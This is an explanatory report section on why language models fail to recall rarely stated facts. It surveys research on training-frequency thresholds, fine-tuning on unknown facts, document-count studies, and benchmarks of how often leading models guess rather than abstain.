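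There are two explanations for this threshold, and both may be right. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each exposure raises the probability a model assigns to a fact, but the gain then fades as the model forgets, so a long gap between exposures can erase it. Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. Training favors whatever most reduces the average prediction error, and a small network reduces it more by storing common patterns of language than by storing a birthday that rarely appears. A larger network has room for both. In their experiments, a network ten times larger could learn facts about fourteen times rarer.

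Developers may not notice when a change in training harms rare facts. Lu and Zhang trained some networks with 4-bit arithmetic, which saves computing power. In web text, these networks needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to a fact to reach the same recall. Yet their loss, the average prediction error developers usually use to judge a training run, was only 2% worse when measured on web pages that contained none of the invented facts.

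### How recall and invention develop during training

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed small networks through training and tested them with sentences whose wording was new for the person concerned. The networks first learned which answers are common in general, such as which cities are frequent birthplaces. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of a model that knows nothing about any individual, before they began to link people to their own details. The flat period grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the training data.

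During the flat period, the networks were forming the internal connections used for recall, which carry information from a name to the place where the answer is needed. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues took the attention patterns (which determine the earlier words a network draws on) from a trained network and imposed them on an untrained one, and the flat period disappeared.

Common facts can therefore help a network learn rare ones, because training on a few people who appear often can build this machinery. Uneven frequencies shortened the flat period but slowed the next stage, because the rarest people then appeared too rarely. Training first on a small group and later on everyone equally worked better than any fixed mixture tested.

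Once the networks could recall people from the training text, they also began to give specific, wrong details with confidence about people who were not in it. Before that, their predictions for unfamiliar people had reflected how common each answer was. The ability to recall one person's birthplace therefore seems to bring a tendency to supply birthplaces for everyone. The networks were somewhat less confident about unfamiliar people, though, and a system for abstention could use that difference to decide when not to answer.

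### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Rare facts can also cause problems when developers fine-tune a pretrained model on sample answers. If those answers contain facts the model never learned in pretraining, fine-tuning trains it to give answers it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on sets of examples with different shares of unknown facts. They put each question to the base model 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. The model was much slower to learn the unknown facts than to reproduce the known ones, and the more unknown facts it learned, the more errors it made on other questions. When they fine-tuned it only on unknown facts, it scored 95.6% on questions that the base model had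 always answered correctly if they stopped early, and 55.8% if they continued until it had learned every example.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. When they trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy on known facts that were not in the training examples fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but it stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts. The drop shrank to about 2 points when they penalised the model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, and the model still learned nearly all the unknown facts.

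Kaplan and colleagues also traced much of the damage to similar names. After fine-tuning on facts about invented places with city-like names, the model began to give wrong locations for real cities. When the new names were random strings of characters, even a million new facts did almost no harm. Many drugs have similar names, such as ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin, so fine-tuning on new drug facts could plausibly disturb old ones, though they did not test this.

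Those errors concern facts that the model could once state correctly. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that fine-tuning also determines what wrong answers a model gives to questions it could never answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions in which the target answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model learned to abstain on other unfamiliar questions. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, the model abstained as often on questions it could answer as on those it could not.

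Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) apply this lesson to ordinary fine-tuning data in *Stick to What You Know*. They split each sample answer into single claims, asked the base model several questions about each claim, and removed the claims it could not recall consistently. They then asked the fine-tuned model, a version of Qwen 3, for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% to 56%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252 and the number of supported claims fell by half. The added caution is probably an improvement for a user with a printed label at hand, but the model still lacks the obscure facts.

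### Repeating and rewriting rare facts

Training repeatedly on the same documents works badly as a way to teach a model rare facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, a 2026 study of continued training, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same documents 100 times. Recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while the usual measure of prediction error still looked good. At no point did the model improve more than a little on names that had been rare in its original pretraining. Chang and colleagues also found that models trained on duplicated text forget faster.

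Rewriting the documents works much better. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on the Wikipedia articles that contain the answers to 3,449 obscure questions. In Active Reading, the model first proposes ways to study an article, such as building a timeline, drawing an analogy or writing a quiz, and then uses each one to produce new text. The amount of training was the same in every case.

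| Training material | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7% |
| The articles, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases of the articles | 26% |
| Questions and answers made from them | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

The question-and-answer material contained the needed answers at least as often as the Active Reading text did, so coverage cannot explain the gap. Lin and colleagues think the gap comes from variety, because the Active Reading texts overlapped least with one another in wording.

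The gains shrink as the body of knowledge grows. Adding more articles, still less than 2% of Wikipedia, substantially lowered accuracy on the original questions until Lin and colleagues raised the learning rate and mixed in a large amount of ordinary text. When they applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens, the model correctly answered 23.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, up from 7.3%. A hospital that wanted a model to learn one set of drug labels would be closer to the smaller experiment than to the one on all of Wikipedia.

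Gu and colleagues raised frequency more efficiently. They condensed Wikipedia biographies into bare entries of name, birth date and occupation, and added these to the training text until they equalled 30% of the original biographies' length. The model learned twenty times as many facts. Removing a random half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts learned, because the remaining half appeared often enough to cross the threshold. The drawback of this second method for safety information is that someone would have to decide which warnings the model should never learn.

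### From invented people to frontier models

Gu and colleagues' scaling rule can be used to guess roughly how these thresholds change for bigger models. If a model with 70 million parameters needs a fact to appear about once in 150 million tokens, one a thousand times larger would need it to appear about once in 430 billion, or around 35 times in a training text of 15 trillion tokens. This guess extrapolates far beyond the model sizes on which they fitted the rule, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They also found that the threshold falls with size in released Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but for those they had to use Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency.

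Invented biographies also differ from safety information in ways that could bias estimates of how much repetition a model needs. The experiments probably overstate the repetition needed for a warning that a model could infer from a drug's family. They may understate it for other warnings, because every template states its fact plainly, right after the person's name. A model might need many more exposures to learn a real contraindication, which may appear in a subordinate clause deep in a label while other documents describe the same drug as safe. Every invented person also has a birthplace, so recall tests never require a model to distinguish a fact it hasn't learned from one that doesn't exist. Questions about drug interactions are difficult because they require that distinction.

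The experiments that set frequency directly leave out the rest of a modern assistant, which may reason at length, search the web or decline to answer. A developer could address much of this omission by planting invented facts at known frequencies in a full-scale training run and then testing the finished assistant on them. Lu and Zhang point out that this kind of measurement requires control over only a small part of the training text.

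## Studies that count facts in training text and compare recall

Researchers can't control how often a real fact appears in training text, so they take a model whose training text is public, estimate how often the text covers each fact, and compare the counts with the model's answers. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), established this method.

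### Counting pairs of names

Kandpal and colleagues looked for pairs of names, because writers can state a fact in many ways and a search for one fixed sentence would miss most of them. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

The count starts with entity linking, in which software matches each name in the training text to an entry in a reference database, so "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. The software lists the documents that mention each entity, then links the names in the question and its answer in the same way. The question's count is the number of documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer.

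A document can contain both names without stating the fact that connects them. To see how often this happens, the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 trivia questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. The reported precision of about 60% includes both groups. If only the first group counts, precision is 33%, and a count of ten represents three or four statements of the fact.

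Drug warnings would be harder to count this way. An article that names both ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis may warn against the drug or describe a patient with the disease who took it for an infection. Articles also name drugs alongside the diseases they treat, so a count of name pairs can't separate indications from contraindications.

Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero because they thought a zero was probably a linking error. Their results therefore don't cover facts missing from the training text, which are the facts the theorems' lower bound on error applies to.

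### How accuracy changes with the count

The researchers tested several families of models closed-book, after showing each model four sample questions with answers. BLOOM-176B, the largest open model at 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about 10 relevant training documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. The pattern also held for other models and for a second set of questions taken from Google searches.

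The number of documents that mention only the subject or only the answer also predicted accuracy overall. But these simpler counts did not predict accuracy on questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. This suggests that when few documents state a fact, having a famous subject does not help a model recall it.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are inherently harder. They used questions that five people had each answered, and compared each person's answer with those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models. Because people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, this result shows that the questions were easy to understand, not that people remember rare facts. Models that received the right paragraph in the prompt followed the human pattern,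 which suggests that their closed-book failures came from poor recall, not from the difficulty of the questions.

To test whether having more relevant documents causes better recall, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, first on a large collection of web text and then on the same collection with some documents removed. They chose 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both did badly on questions that had few.

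The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general but can't explain why the loss was so much larger for well-covered facts. The experiment is good evidence that models learn answers from these documents, but it is weaker evidence about rare facts. Deletion cuts a fact's document count to about zero, so the experiment can't show what would happen if 1,000 documents became 10. The first model also failed so often on rare facts that deletion could lower accuracy only slightly. The best evidence on small changes in exposure still comes from invented facts.

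In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) came closer to counting statements of the fact itself. For each question, they searched 97 million educational web pages, took the 100 best matches, kept those that contained the answer, and had a language model judge whether the surrounding text answered the question. They tested nanochat, a family of small models trained on those pages. The larger versions, with about 2 billion parameters, were more than twice as accurate on questions answered by 51 or more documents as on questions answered by 1 to 5. When the search found no document with the answer, a version with 1.9 billion parameters was right on only 0.8% of questions in one set and 1.5% in another.

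The smallest version, with 561 million parameters, was no more accurate on facts that appeared more often in the training text. Gu, Jedidi and Lin suggest that it lacks the capacity to memorise facts. But it answered only 2–3% of the Google questions correctly even when the prompt included the passage containing the answer, so it may simply be bad at answering questions.

### Popularity as a substitute for counting

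Researchers who can't see a model's training text have to estimate how often a fact appears in it, usually from the subject's popularity. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) built PopQA, 14,000 questions about subjects that range from obscure to famous. They measured popularity by monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. Page views are easy to collect, and researchers can use them for models such as GPT-3 whose training text is secret.

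GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Some of the correct answers in that 19% may have been guesses, because models often gave the most common answer, such as "red" for a colour, and could infer a person's nationality from their name. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something belongs to, and hardly varied with the subject's popularity. Mallen and colleagues also used popularity to decide when a model should look facts up.

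PopQA accepts a reply that contains any one of the correct answers, which is too lenient for a list of contraindications. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) introduces a stricter test for rarely mentioned facts that have several verified answers. It counts recall as complete only if the reply gives every verified answer and nothing false.

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked language models 18,000 questions about films, books, academic work and general topics. They ranked the subjects by popularity, measured by votes or views where available and otherwise by the number of recorded facts or works. The most popular subjects, which together account for a third of all popularity, form the "head". Those that account for the next third form the "torso", and the rest form the "tail", which includes more than 99.9% of the films. The researchers instructed the models to answer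 "unsure" when they were not confident.

| Model and group | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40% | 23% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33% | 20% | 47% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19% | 16% | 65% | 46% |
| Llama 2 (70B), head | 16% | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Llama 2 (70B), torso | 13% | 33% | 54% | 71% |
| Llama 2 (70B), tail | 6% | 39% | 55% | 86% |

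Llama 2 and GPT-4 both knew less about obscure subjects than well-known ones. Llama 2 gave more wrong answers about obscure subjects, while GPT-4 gave fewer because it abstained much more often. When either model did answer, it was more likely to be wrong about an obscure subject than a well-known one.

These comparisons vary how popular the subject is, whereas the ciprofloxacin warning is a rarely stated fact about a popular subject. In a test closer to this case, Sun and colleagues sorted their general questions by how common the *type* of fact was and found no consistent effect. GPT-4 was right on 43% of questions about common types and 37% about rare ones, while ChatGPT scored 19% and 22%. But they measured commonness by how many entries in a database include that type of fact. A database could list contraindications for every drug even if hardly anyone writes about a particular contraindication,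 so this result offers little reassurance about rare warnings.

Page views have the same weakness. They give every fact about ciprofloxacin the same score, and they measure what people read rather than what they write. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) compared page views with direct counts. They marked where each entity appears in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and then trained twelve models of up to a billion parameters on that text. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy on PopQA better than page views did, and better than counts of the subject or the answer alone. The same held for models trained on text from beyond Wikipedia.

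Their work also shows that simple text searches can be unreliable. "Buffalo", for example, may mean a city, an animal or a football team. When the researchers searched for an entity's name and all its aliases, ignoring capitalization, only 27% of the passages at the deepest level of the search were about that entity. With their own method, at least 97% of passages were about the right entity.

### Whether larger models learn the long tail

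Kandpal and colleagues found that larger BLOOM models did better on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Each time the number of parameters was multiplied by a fixed amount, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount. They extended this trend to estimate how large a model would need to be to match people, or a strong system trained for the task. They give an estimate of about a quadrillion parameters in the introduction and more than a quintillion, a thousand times as many, in the section on scaling. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B.

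Other researchers found even less benefit from larger models. On PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for GPT-3. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. Gottesman and colleagues found that increasing a model from 170 million to a billion parameters hardly helped with facts that appeared in fewer than 100 passages. The findings differ partly because researchers define rarity differently, and Badhe and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition. A fact that appears in 100 documents in a huge web collection makes up a much smaller share of the text than one that appears in 100 Wikipedia passages.

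Recent models have done far better than the BLOOM line suggests. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, researchers at Google and the Technion tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the text leading up to a fact to test whether it had stored the fact. They then asked four questions about it, two with the subject and answer reversed, and required the model to answer all four correctly more than half the time.

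Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages. Without extra reasoning, it passed the four-question test on 63% of the stored facts, or about 60% of all the facts in that group. The corresponding figure for the most-viewed fifth was 84%. Reasoning before answering raised recall of the stored rare facts by 20 percentage points.

The comparison is rough because these questions differ from Kandpal and colleagues', and developers are likely to include even little-read Wikipedia pages in training. Google has not disclosed the model's size, but a quadrillion parameters would be about 600 times as many as in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large open model from 2026. It's much more likely that the extrapolation was wrong than that Google's model is that large. The extrapolation was based on models from one family that differed only in size, while developers have since also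 used more training text, improved their methods and taught models to reason before they answer.

A newer extrapolation is less extreme but has its own problems. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference was real and accurate, and another model judged whether it was relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic.

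However, the 0.43 comes from at most ten references on a single topic. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with the number of published works. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model did so well overall that there was little variation for frequency to explain. If so, the contrast between the two extreme topics is a poor basis for predictions about the long tail.

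Their fitted formula also shows how much depends on what researchers count. For 16 open models, it is

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the model's size, which has to be in billions of parameters for the numbers to work, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 inside the brackets. To add as much through S, a topic would need about 1,600 times as many published works. In the training experiments by Gu, Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, a tenfold larger network could learn facts about fourteen times rarer.

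These figures need not conflict, because a larger literature mostly contains more papers rather than more mentions of each one. A reference's citation count is a better guide to how often its details appear in text. The references recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. The larger model could recall less-cited papers, but a fiftyfold increase in size only cut the median to a third.

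*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the rarity of facts to estimate the size of closed models. It sorts questions into seven tiers and pairs each tier with the size at which models begin to answer reliably. "Obscure knowledge" corresponds to 32–235 billion parameters and "long-tail knowledge" to 1–10 trillion, while the last tier is meant to be beyond all current models. The match between tier and size is partly built in, because the procedure moves a question to another tier or drops it if a set of reference models does better or worse on it than its tier implies. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that larger models know rarer facts.

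### How much frequency leaves unexplained

The rise in BLOOM's accuracy from 25% to above 55% is an average over many questions. Predicting whether a model will get a particular question right is much harder. On PopQA, the correlation between a subject's popularity and a correct answer was only about 0.1 for one of the smallest models and 0.4 for GPT-3. Squaring 0.4 suggests that popularity accounted for about 16% of the variation in GPT-3's results, although a correlation with a yes/no outcome tends to understate the strength of a relationship.

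In Smith and colleagues' data on 16 open models, model size explained 42% of the variation in scores, and the number of published works explained another 18%. Some of the remaining 40% comes from training, since scores differed by as much as 0.23 between models of the same size. Some is probably unexplained because the number of published works is only an estimate of how often a reference appears in training text, so a direct count might explain more.

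Direct word counts are not much better at predicting whether a model will answer correctly. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted how often the short phrases in a question appear in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train RedPajama, another open model. In a random pair of one correctly and one wrongly answered question from open-ended question sets, the correctly answered question has the more common wording only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability that the model assigned to its answer was a better guide.

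Adding the word counts to that probability helped a little. On trivia questions, the accuracy of a simple error detector rose from 77% to 78%. On the Google questions it rose from 59% to 73%, but this overstates the benefit, because a plain cut-off on the model's probability already reached 64% and results varied widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues also found that the answers with the most common wording were often wrong because the model had used stock phrases, so common wording does not mean that a text states the fact.

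Even an accurate count would leave much of a model's recall unexplained. Between training checkpoints, the billion-parameter model in *LMEnt* learned about 8% of the facts that had just appeared in one to ten passages, and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared in more than a thousand. The form of a mention may be one reason. For very frequent facts, the model did better when passages named both the subject and the answer instead of using pronouns or descriptions. This made no difference for the rarest facts, so something else must explain why the model learned some of them and not others.

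The singleton rate in the theorems is harder to measure in real text than any of these counts, because software that fails to recognise a paraphrase can count a fact that appears twice as a singleton. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) used real scientific data but set the rate themselves. They fine-tuned two open models to propose a material's formula from a description of its properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once, from none to all. This definition of a singleton is looser than the one in the theorems, because one combination of elements can form several materials.

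As the singleton rate rose, the models proposed more correct formulas that were absent from their training examples. When the researchers tested one of the models on held-out materials from the same database, it also proposed more false ones. This fits the theory, in which singletons make a model go beyond its training text, but here the facts follow patterns, so some guesses were right. The increase in correct formulas held when the researchers kept the number of distinct element combinations fixed, a control that Miao and Kearns's experiments lacked. That test counted only correct formulas, so it doesn't settle whether singletons alone increase false statements.

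### Why researchers can't run this test on leading models

Developers of the leading models keep their training text secret, so outsiders can only count facts in a public collection and assume that the secret one is similar, as Kandpal and colleagues did for GPT-3. Their results give this assumption some support. They ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public collections, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean identical order. This agreement also led them to doubt that adding more kinds of web text would help much with rare facts.

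However, trivia is a favourable case for estimating how common a fact is in training text. Ranking medical facts by frequency would probably give very different results for drug labels and web pages. Developers can also filter, repeat or rewrite their training text. If a developer rewrites an obscure article in fifty ways, the article's facts will still look rare in page views and public web text, but they will no longer be rare in training.

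The counting takes fairly little computing. Kandpal and colleagues linked the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text in about three weeks on one machine with 128 processor cores. A developer could count how many documents state each warning on a list of drug labels and publish the counts without releasing the training text.

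## Tests of leading models: guessing or abstaining on obscure questions

A fact's rarity in training text can explain why a model does not know it, but not why the model answers anyway. Leading models differ widely in how readily they guess.

### Measuring how often a model guesses

The basic figures from a closed-book test are accuracy, error rate and abstention rate, which are the shares of all questions that a model gets right, gets wrong and declines to answer. Many recent reports also give a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread.

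The figure usually comes from a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law. Models take the test without web search or other tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, gives this definition:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

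According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is calculated only over the 43% of responses that were not correct, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions (86% of 43%) and gave a partial answer or none on about 6%. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 39% were wrong.

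The hallucination rate can rise even when a model makes no more errors. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong, and abstains on the other 25. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined, which is 25/50, or 50%. If the model then learns the answers to the 25 questions it skipped, it still makes 25 errors, but its rate rises to 25/25, or 100%.

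A low rate can also be misleading, because a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. On the leaderboard for the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the best, with 1%.

### Asking a model twice

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a simple check could stop models from guessing. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system kept the first answer if they agreed and replied "I don't know" if they didn't.

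The published scores imply the following results, before and after the check:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

For every 100 questions, the check prevented GPT-5 from giving 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones. That is an excellent tradeoff if a wrong answer could injure someone, but it would lower GPT-5's score from 49% to 42% on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

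The check works because a model that is guessing often gives a different answer the second time. It misses errors that the model repeats. Two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers passed the check, so consistency doesn't show that an answer is correct.

Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, worded as partial credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty for errors. When the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the credit for a right one, this instruction alone raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models were evidently able to withhold some of their guesses when the stated scoring rewarded abstaining.

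The four models generally abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, with one exception, but they still answered too often at the larger penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the consistency check, so a model that always abstained would have beaten them with a score of zero. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

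The results suggest that a warning in the prompt about the consequences of errors doesn't by itself make a model cautious enough. They are weaker evidence of which company's model is safest now, because the questions were trivia and the researchers ran the models at their default settings in February 2026.

### Whether guessing has declined

Guessing has declined sharply in some families of models and increased in others. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a large fall for OpenAI, and the news site The Decoder reported one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models went the other way. The Decoder found that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same of Claude Fable 5.1. All the hallucination rates below come from the original version of AA-Omniscience:

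| Earlier model | Later model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% → 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 92% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | 36% → 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% → 73% |

GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose by 4 points while its hallucination rate fell, so it became more cautious without giving fewer right answers. Fable 5.1's accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, but its wrong answers increased from about 22% of all questions to about 24%. It was still wrong far less often than GPT-5.5, which erred on 37%. Most of that difference comes from Fable 5.1 answering more questions correctly, since the two models' hallucination rates are fairly close.

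A model's knowledge and its caution seem to depend on different things. Artificial Analysis (June 2026) noted a strong relationship between accuracy and size among models whose parameters are public. The rates in the table, by contrast, rose or fell by as much as 41 points from one release to the next.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version that left out questions that had become too easy. On this version, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. But Fable 5.1, which took both, had a rate of 73% on the old version and, judging by its other scores, about 69% on the new one. So the change of questions is unlikely to explain why the Gemini 4 rates are so low.

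The same page gives a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, of 54 for Carbon and 46 for Fable 5.1. Together with the models' other figures, these scores imply that Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on 5%, while Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and wrong on 22%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave nine more right answers per hundred questions and seventeen more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

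At a penalty of 9, Carbon would still score about 18 points per hundred questions, while Fable 5.1 would score about −130. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February all scored worse at that penalty than they would have by abstaining on every question. By the autumn, at least one leading model could score better than that, although on a different set of questions.

Developers' own figures can be very different from independent ones. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the reported hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in a later one. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Both companies found the newer model better, but a hospital that took 2% as the chance of a false answer to an obscure question would be badly misled.

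None of these overall rates applies specifically to drug warnings or court rules. AA-Omniscience averages health and law with business, software, science and the humanities, and doesn't sort its questions by how often the answer appears in training text. The test shows how a model behaves when it doesn't produce the right answer, but not how much rarity contributes to those failures.

### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

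Some of the best evidence on why models answer when they should abstain comes from studying their internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the output changed.

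By default, this model declined to answer. A question activated features that lead to a reply such as "I can't answer that", but a familiar name activated other features that suppressed them, so the model answered. Asked about Michael Jordan, the model replied that he plays basketball. It declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model stated that Batkin plays chess.

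This arrangement fails when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of abstaining, and it then gave a plausible answer.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some internal features were active for films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could recall facts about, and others for those it could not. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the model refuse questions about well-known subjects, and strengthening the "known" features made it answer questions about unfamiliar ones. Because the researchers changed the features directly, this is evidence that the features affect whether the model answers.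 But both studies used models much weaker than today's, so they cannot establish that newer models, which may reason at length before answering, work the same way.

If they do, the ciprofloxacin warning is a particularly risky case. The drug's name appears in thousands of documents about infections, so it would tend to suppress the default refusal whether or not the model has learned about myasthenia gravis. A little-known drug's name would be less likely to do so. Confident errors may therefore be most likely on rare facts about famous drugs, rather than on the most obscure drugs. Neither study tested this on medical questions, but it would fit Sun and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 abstained more often on obscure subjects than on famous ones.

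A model may have stored a fact that it can't immediately recall (a "lost key"), so a sense of familiarity isn't always misplaced. Dickson (2026) reports in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall about a third of facts without extra reasoning. If these models always abstained after a failed first attempt, they would withhold many answers they could have found by reasoning longer.

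### When a common association displaces the right answer

A model can also answer wrongly when it has learned the relevant fact and recalls it correctly in another context. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a very frequent association in training text can override the rarer one needed to answer a question. One of their examples asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models advise walking, because so much text links short distances with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

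They express the idea as a competition between two routes to an answer. Under their assumptions, roughly,

odds of the common answer over the right one ≥ (frequency of the common association / frequency of the right one) × (confidence in the common answer / confidence in the right one).

The confidence terms describe how strongly each association, once active, points to its own answer. If the terms are equal and the common association is 50 times as frequent as the other, the odds favour the wrong answer by at least 50 to 1.

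The formula depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else in the question shifts the balance between the two associations. Real models clearly use the rest of the question, or they would almost never get such questions right. Hu and colleagues say the assumption suits cases where the two competing cues rarely appeared together in training. If the cues often appeared together, the model may have learned which one matters.

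Their experiments are more persuasive than the formula. For each pair of similar scientists, the researchers wrote a description that fitted both, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose between the two. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models saw only the candidates' names. Many models chose the wrong scientist even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately, so a lack of knowledge can't explain all the errors.

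In a further set of 500 everyday problems like the car wash problem, none of which requires obscure facts, the Gemini model was wrong on 3.6%, the GPT model on 8.8%, the Claude model on 16.2% and the DeepSeek model on 36.4%. The models had to pick one of two options, so the tests can't show whether they would have expressed doubt in a free reply. The tests also measure only behaviour, so the competition between associations is an interpretation of the results.

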